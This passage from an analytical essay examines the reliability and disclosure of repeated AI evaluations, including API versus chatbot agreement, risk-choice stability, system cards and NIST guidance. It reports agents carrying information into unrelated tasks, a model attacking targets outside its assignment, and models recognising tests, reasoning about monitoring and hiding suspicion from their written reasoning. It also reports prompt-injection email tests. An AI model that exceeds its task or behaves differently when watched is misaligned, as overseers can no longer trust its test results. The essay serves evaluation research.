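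OpenAI tested how earlier tasks affect later ones by giving dots a first task, five or ten related tasks and then a final task, all in the same environment. An agent moderately exceeded its task, for example by carrying information into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of sequences with five tasks in the middle and 19.7% of those with ten. Longer sequences give an agent more chances to go wrong. If every task carried the same independent risk, 8.6% over seven tasks would become about 14% over twelve. The rest of the increase may be due to accumulated context or chance.

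Memory also affects how much evidence a set of results provides. In another test, dots received 500 emails, 166 of them malicious, in each of 100 sessions. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, this would make a success rate above about 0.02% unlikely. But an agent that became suspicious after the first malicious email might have rejected the other 165 for that reason. If each session counts as one trial, the results only make it unlikely that attacks would succeed in more than about 3% of sessions. In a second test, the agent saw each new version of an attack in a fresh context without the earlier versions, so they could not have made it suspicious.

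### When one version recognises the test

Model versions may differ in how often they recognise a test, so the same score can reflect different behaviour. A patient, by contrast, knows at both interviews that a clinician is assessing them. If this knowledge affects their answers equally each time, it does not explain a change in score.

In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning that it suspected it was being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra, according to findings Mowshowitz lists. Training may be partly responsible, since OpenAI found that models from o3 onwards reasoned more about how they would be graded or monitored over the course of some of their reinforcement learning.

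Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on alignment tests from one model to the next mean that developers are losing ground. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises one test in ten, its overall rate is 9.2%. Its successor has the same overall rate and also misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises, but it recognises half of them, so it must misbehave in 16.4% of the others.

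That conclusion assumes that models behave better when they recognize a test, which may not always be true. OpenAI points out that a model could become careless because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, but still attacked targets outside its assignment. The institute could not say how much these suspicions influenced the model's actions.

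OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on only the tasks where neither model wrote anything suggesting it suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags on these tasks, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks, so stated suspicion doesn't explain its improvement. This check misses suspicion that a model doesn't write down, and GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A similar check for GPT-6.2 Astra would be more informative than its average score but would have the same weakness.

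### Copies and archives

Some differences between models and people make models easier to compare over time. A tester can copy a snapshot of a model and run the old and new versions side by side, on the same day and with the same harness and scorer. A psychologist who improves a questionnaire can't give it to last year's patients as they were then, but when OpenAI revised several of its alignment tests in September, it could also give the new tests to older models.

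Testers who run two versions side by side must still decide which settings to match. Willison had several models draw a pelican on a bicycle at different effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 88.7 cents at the highest level and 17.7 cents at the next level down, while GPT-6 Astra's cost 63.2 and 33.9 cents. Given the prices per token, the new version generated roughly 75% more tokens than the old one at the highest level and 35% fewer at the next. Much of this could be chance, since each model made only one drawing per level. But two versions may use very different numbers of tokens at the same named setting, so testers should report both the setting and each version's token count.

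An archived snapshot can also be retested years later with no loss of ability and no memory of the first attempt. Anyone who keeps the weights, the harness and suitable hardware can retest an open-weight model. Once a provider withdraws a commercial model from its API, only the provider can retest it.

Tests can disappear as well. OpenAI retired two of its tests for malicious instructions hidden in other content because recent models were scoring too close to the maximum. A researcher who wants to compare GPT-6 Astra with a model from 2030 may therefore have neither the old model nor the old test. Outside testers can prepare by running both versions while the provider still offers them and saving the complete answers. A later researcher could rescore those answers with a new scorer, but could not learn how the old model would have answered a new question.

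## What AI evaluation reports disclose about their reruns

Researchers who return to saved answers years later will also need to know when and how the original testers obtained them. Two papers from 2026 use the term "test-retest" for their own reruns, but neither compares results from two occasions separated by a known interval.

### Retest agreement through an API and a chatbot

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* compares seven AI systems on nine benchmarks, through both the API and the consumer chatbot. Its retest measure is the chance that two runs are both right or both wrong on the same item. The researchers did five runs, which makes ten pairs. If a system gets an item right four times and wrong once, six of the ten pairs match, so agreement on that item is 60%. The paper averages agreement over the items in each benchmark and reports an API figure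 and a chatbot figure for each of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark.

Overall, agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chatbots. The difference was largest for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test in which the system fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options. The model's runs agreed on 95.9% of items through the API and 77.5% through the chatbot.

The measure does not correct for chance, but we can make the correction from the published accuracies, in the same way as for kappa:

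| System, benchmark and access | Accuracy | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande, API | 94.0% | 95.9% | 88.7% | .64 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande, chatbot | 75.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% | .40 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, AA-Omniscience, API | 50.4% | 84.6% | 50.0% | .69 |

The chatbot was still less consistent on WinoGrande after the correction, so its lower accuracy does not fully explain the difference. The last row shows why the correction matters. GPT 5.3 Instant's API agreement on AA-Omniscience, a set of expert-level factual questions, was the lowest of all 63 combinations, but its corrected figure is higher than that of the result with 95.9% uncorrected agreement.

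The published figures also suggest that some of the WinoGrande runs went much worse than others. Over the five pairs of runs, the gap between API and chatbot accuracy had a standard error of 4.9 points, so its standard deviation from run to run was about 11 points (4.9 × √5). If the results had varied independently from item to item, the agreement figures would imply a standard deviation of only about 3 points. For the same system on ARC, a set of science questions, this calculation predicts a standard error of 0.4 points, close to the published 0.5.

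On WinoGrande, something probably affected many answers in the same run. The researchers rotated their runs among several accounts, and OpenAI may have treated the accounts differently. They checked for differences between accounts, but on another benchmark and with GPT 5.3 Instant. A fault lasting a few hours could have had the same effect. The score and starting time of each run would help readers judge between these explanations.

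The paper gives the first and last day of testing for every combination, which is more than many psychological studies give for their retests. These periods range from one day to eight, and all five WinoGrande runs of GPT 5.4 Thinking were on 8 March 2026. But the paper does not give the gap between runs. The researchers limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, and five chatbot runs of 133 items require 665 queries. The five runs took at least 12 hours if the limit applied to all accounts together, but could have been simultaneous if it applied to each account separately.

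The researchers controlled the interval between API and chatbot queries much more tightly. They sent each question to both within seconds of each other, so that a model update could not fall between the two. This was the right priority for comparing them, but it does not show how long either result will last.

They also used the recorded times of about 50,000 calls to check whether correctness depended on the time of testing. For every system, the hour and the day of the week each explained about 0.1% of the variation or less, which is evidence against a regular daily or weekly pattern. This check did not test whether two runs agree less as the gap between them grows, and it would barely detect a fault that affected a few hours of one benchmark.

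The paper gives exact versions for only some of the systems. It lists a snapshot dated 5 March 2026 for GPT 5.4, but only an alias, gpt-5.3-chat-latest, for GPT 5.3 Instant. That alias could have pointed to different weights in March and in May, when the researchers tested different benchmarks. Nobody outside the companies can tell which snapshot produced a chatbot's answer. The paper also gives no dated version for the scorer, GPT-4o mini, although one of the researchers checked 1,280 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 98.7% of them.

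Hidden instructions may explain part of the chatbots' lower consistency. When the researchers added approximate copies of these instructions to their API requests, agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chatbots' level, but the gap in accuracy remained.

### Repeated choices between a gamble and a sure amount

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, use "test-retest reliability" to mean how much a model's choices vary across separate runs of the same prompt. They asked models to choose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens of play money and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They presented each of the 11 choices 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and fitted a curve to find the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which a model would choose either option equally often. A model that always picks the higher expected payoff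 switches at about 10 tokens.

To measure stability, the researchers used the observed choices to simulate 2,000 new sets of answers, calculated a certainty equivalent from each, and took the standard deviation. This shows how much random sampling alone would move the result. They did not repeat the procedure after an interval, so the standard deviation cannot show whether the model would make the same choices next month. It is also in tokens, which makes it more like a standard error of measurement than a test-retest coefficient.

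The researchers separately measured how far the certainty equivalent moved when they changed details that should not matter. All the figures below are in tokens, and smaller ones mean greater stability:

| Model | Spread from sampling | Change from reversing the options | Change from showing the sure amounts together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
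| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others. The error probably arose because the paper uses the name "sampling stability" for a number that rises as stability falls. Even for Opus 5, the spread from sampling was less than a third of the one-token step between sure amounts. Changing how the amounts appeared moved its certainty equivalent nearly five times as far as sampling did, an effect that repeated runs of a single prompt would not have revealed.

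Gemini's spread of only 0.002 means that its choices hardly ever varied, but the test did not necessarily locate its preference to within a few thousandths of a token. A model that always gambles when the sure amount is 9 and never when it is 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, though it could switch anywhere between those amounts. For this reason, Mikaelson and colleagues give such models a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98 in a related test.

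The researchers tested 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes per generation. At every size, the spread from sampling fell with each generation, except from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.6 mini. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones. The models also became less cautious. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends arise because newer models increasingly calculate the expected payoff and act on it. Older models came closer to the expected payoff when the prompt asked them to reason first or showed all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. If they are right, the high stability is weak evidence of a lasting attitude to risk, just as giving the same answer to 7 × 8 on two days reveals little about a person's temperament. GPT-5.6 Sol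 was almost perfectly repeatable in the token game, but in gambles for dollars it went from risk-neutral at an expected payoff of $10 to somewhat cautious at $10 million.

The researchers could obtain a test-retest coefficient in the psychological sense by retesting all their models a month later and correlating the two sets of certainty equivalents. The coefficient might not be very informative, because when nine models chose on their own behalf, five had the same certainty equivalent, 9.50. The correlation would depend heavily on the other four, especially Llama 4 Maverick at 10.44 and Opus 5 at 9.10.

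Refusals raise another reporting problem. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused to answer so often. In one task about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% of the time when the sure option was. A stability figure based only on its answers would have left out the main way its behaviour varied.

### What system cards and leaderboards disclose

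Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) both report SWE-bench Pro scores as averages over five runs. Readers can use the number of runs to estimate the error in these scores. If these agents vary as much as the median agent Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a five-run average has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A two-point lead over another five-run average would then be only about twice the standard error of the difference.

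That estimate uses the spread of other agents' scores on a different benchmark. Printing the five scores would take one line and let readers estimate the spread directly. Their estimate would still be rough, because with five runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimated one. Results for each task would allow a more precise estimate.

Google says it used an internal version of its Antigravity harness for SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders can rerun the benchmark with their own harness, but they will not know whether the model, the harness or chance caused any difference in score. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google used the benchmark's default harness, Terminus 2, which is easier to match. It ran its own models and took the other companies' scores from the public leaderboard. The scores in such a table can therefore come from different testers and different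 dates.

According to a post by the marketing company Digital Applied (2026), the scores in Anthropic's Fable 5 card are averages over five trials with default sampling and maximum reasoning effort, unless the card notes otherwise. Its figures for competitors come from their own cards. Scores from different testers may not match. For example, Anthropic's and Harbor's results for the same configuration of GPT-5.5 were two points apart.

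Reasoning effort can matter far more than the choice of seed. Digital Applied reports that Fable 5's score on FrontierCode Diamond, a coding benchmark, rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on another test, Vending-Bench, from "max" to "high". It also corrected several figures that used the name Mythos instead of Fable. Anyone who tried to reproduce the results from the first version could have used the wrong setting or the wrong model. Anthropic listed these corrections with a date, so readers can check whether the copy they used was affected.

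The number of attempts can also mean two different things. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) averages eight runs on the nine theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, which makes the score more precise. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of physics problems, it reports pass@8, or success in at least one of eight attempts, which changes what the score measures. A model with a 20% chance on every problem would average 20% over eight runs but have a pass@8 of 83%.

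Gemini also judged the chemistry answers against the official solutions. Independent experts confirmed that the performance was at gold-medal level, which is good evidence for that broad claim. Their confirmation is less helpful for comparing the exact score with a later model's, because a newer version of the judge may have graded the later model.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, also has a change log. Six days later, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model and added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning applies even to a perfect score over many reruns, since every run may have shared a condition whose effect was never tested.

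A document's date does not show when its tests took place. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one date for each card, when the company published or updated it, such as 13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon. The Gemini 3.5 Flash evaluation gives its results "as of May, 2026", while GardenBench gives both the day and the hour. A month is too vague to match scores with a short-lived incident such as the worst hour of Anthropic's server fault.

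Public evaluation suites have an advantage here, because one organisation tests all the models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's general settings and discloses its prompts and scoring criteria. It uses a temperature of 0 for models that do not reason before answering and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another. These defaults are sensible, but a difference in consistency between two models could come from a difference in temperature.

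The next table lists the main details from these documents and from the Terminal-Bench leaderboards. The sample is too small to show how common any practice is.

| Detail | Examples of what the documents disclose | What the detail leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Five for SWE-bench Pro (Anthropic and Google); eight for the chemistry problems (Google); at least five trials per task on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard | How far apart the runs were in score |
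| Error bars | Intervals for reruns of the same 89 tasks on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard | How scores would change with other tasks or harnesses |
| Sampling | Default sampling, according to Digital Applied; a temperature of 0 or 0.6 at Artificial Analysis | Whether each run had a new sampling seed |
| Snapshot | A dated one for GPT 5.4 and an alias for GPT 5.3 in the comparison of APIs and chatbots | Which weights the alias led to |
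| Dates | A month (Google); the first and last day of testing (the comparison of APIs and chatbots) | The time between two runs |
| Harness | An internal version of Antigravity; Terminus 2 (Google) | The version number |
| Scorer | Gemini (Google); GPT-4o mini (the comparison of APIs and chatbots) | The snapshot that did the scoring |

### What official guidance covers

In early 2026, NIST sought comments on a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), a set of voluntary practices meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. Researchers who study the reliability of AI agents wrote Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) and considered their findings directly relevant to the draft.

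General guidance still only partly covers the reliability of agents. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to them. It refers readers to NIST's AI 800-2 and an example protocol from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, for guidance on topics such as agent reliability and harness design. The document also leaves out the interpretation of results, which would include how long a score remains valid.

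A companion NIST publication, AI 800-3, recommends generalized linear mixed models for the statistical analysis. These estimate several sources of variation at once, much as generalizability theory does. NIST tried the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that it could measure uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods while also estimating how hard each item was. A mixed model can include a term for the day of testing, but only if the testers ran the benchmark on several days and recorded the dates.

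Some research papers recommend more specific disclosures. The comparison of APIs and chatbots recommends that benchmark reports state how testers accessed the model and in what setting. The LeetCode study suggests recording the time of every request, which would let anyone calculate the interval between two runs. This is close to the rule in the 2014 Standards, which explicitly call for reporting the interval but apply to tests of people.

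### A completed reliability statement

Suppose that testers want to report a score on LedgerTest, an invented benchmark of 400 bookkeeping tasks. They have access to the model only through its provider's API. An adequate statement could read as follows:

> Model A (snapshot of 20 August 2026) passed an average of 71.7% of the 400 tasks in LedgerTest 1.2 over 20 runs. The testers ran it at 09:00 and 21:00 UTC each day from 7 to 11 September and from 5 to 9 October 2026. Every run used a new sampling seed, a fresh session, the default temperature and high reasoning effort. The prompts, the harness (version 2.3) and the scoring code (version 1.2) did not change, but the provider does not disclose changes to its serving software. The average was 72.0% in September and 71.4% in October, a change of −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to +0.8). The standard deviation was 1.2 points between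 runs on the same day, with a further 0.5 points between days. Two runs on the same day gave the same result on 88.5% of tasks, and two runs four weeks apart did so on 88.1%, compared with 59% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the model's score on bookkeeping tasks of this kind in general is 67.9% to 75.5%. Of the 8,000 attempts, 31 ran out of time and counted as failures. An open-weight control model averaged 54.1% in September and 54.3% in October.

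Someone who reruns the benchmark once under the same conditions should usually get a score within about 2.6 points of 71.7%, so a result of 68% would suggest that something had changed. A company with its own bookkeeping tasks should use the wider interval. The testers did not vary the harness, and the statement gives no estimate of how the model would do with a different one.

The figure of 0.5 points between days is rough. With only ten days of testing, the results are also compatible with no difference between days. The October result makes a fall of more than two points unlikely, but it does not show that the model was unchanged.

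If each attempt costs 50 cents, one run costs $200 and all 20 cost $4,000. The burden of the separate items is very uneven:

| Item | Burden on the testers |
|---|---|
| Snapshot, settings and versions | A few minutes, or none if the harness saves them automatically |
| Dates and times | Almost none, since ordinary logs contain them |
| Attempts that failed or went unanswered | A count from the logs and a scoring rule chosen in advance |
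| Spread between runs on one day | At least one extra run, for $200 |
| Spread between days | No extra runs, but several days of waiting |
| Change over four weeks | Ten more runs, for $2,000, and a month of waiting |
| Agreement between runs and the interval for similar tasks | Some arithmetic, if the testers kept the result of every attempt |
| Control model | Suitable hardware and 20 more runs |

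The first three items take so little effort to report that there is no good reason to leave them out. Outside testers of a chatbot can report the name shown on the screen and the date, even though they cannot report the snapshot.

The month-long wait is the hardest item for developers, who usually want to publish a system card on the day of release. They could publish the September results first and add the October results later as a dated update, in the kind of change log that Anthropic and OpenAI already use for corrections.

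Testers with less money could do one run in September and one in October for $400. Even if they already knew the two standard deviations from earlier work, the interval for the change would be about ±3.6 points instead of ±1.4. Testers with only one afternoon can still report their results honestly: "Five runs between 14:00 and 17:00 UTC on 7 September 2026 scored 70.8, 71.3, 71.8, 72.5 and 73.8%, with no later retest." If they also report the snapshot, settings and versions, someone else could do the October runs and make the comparison.
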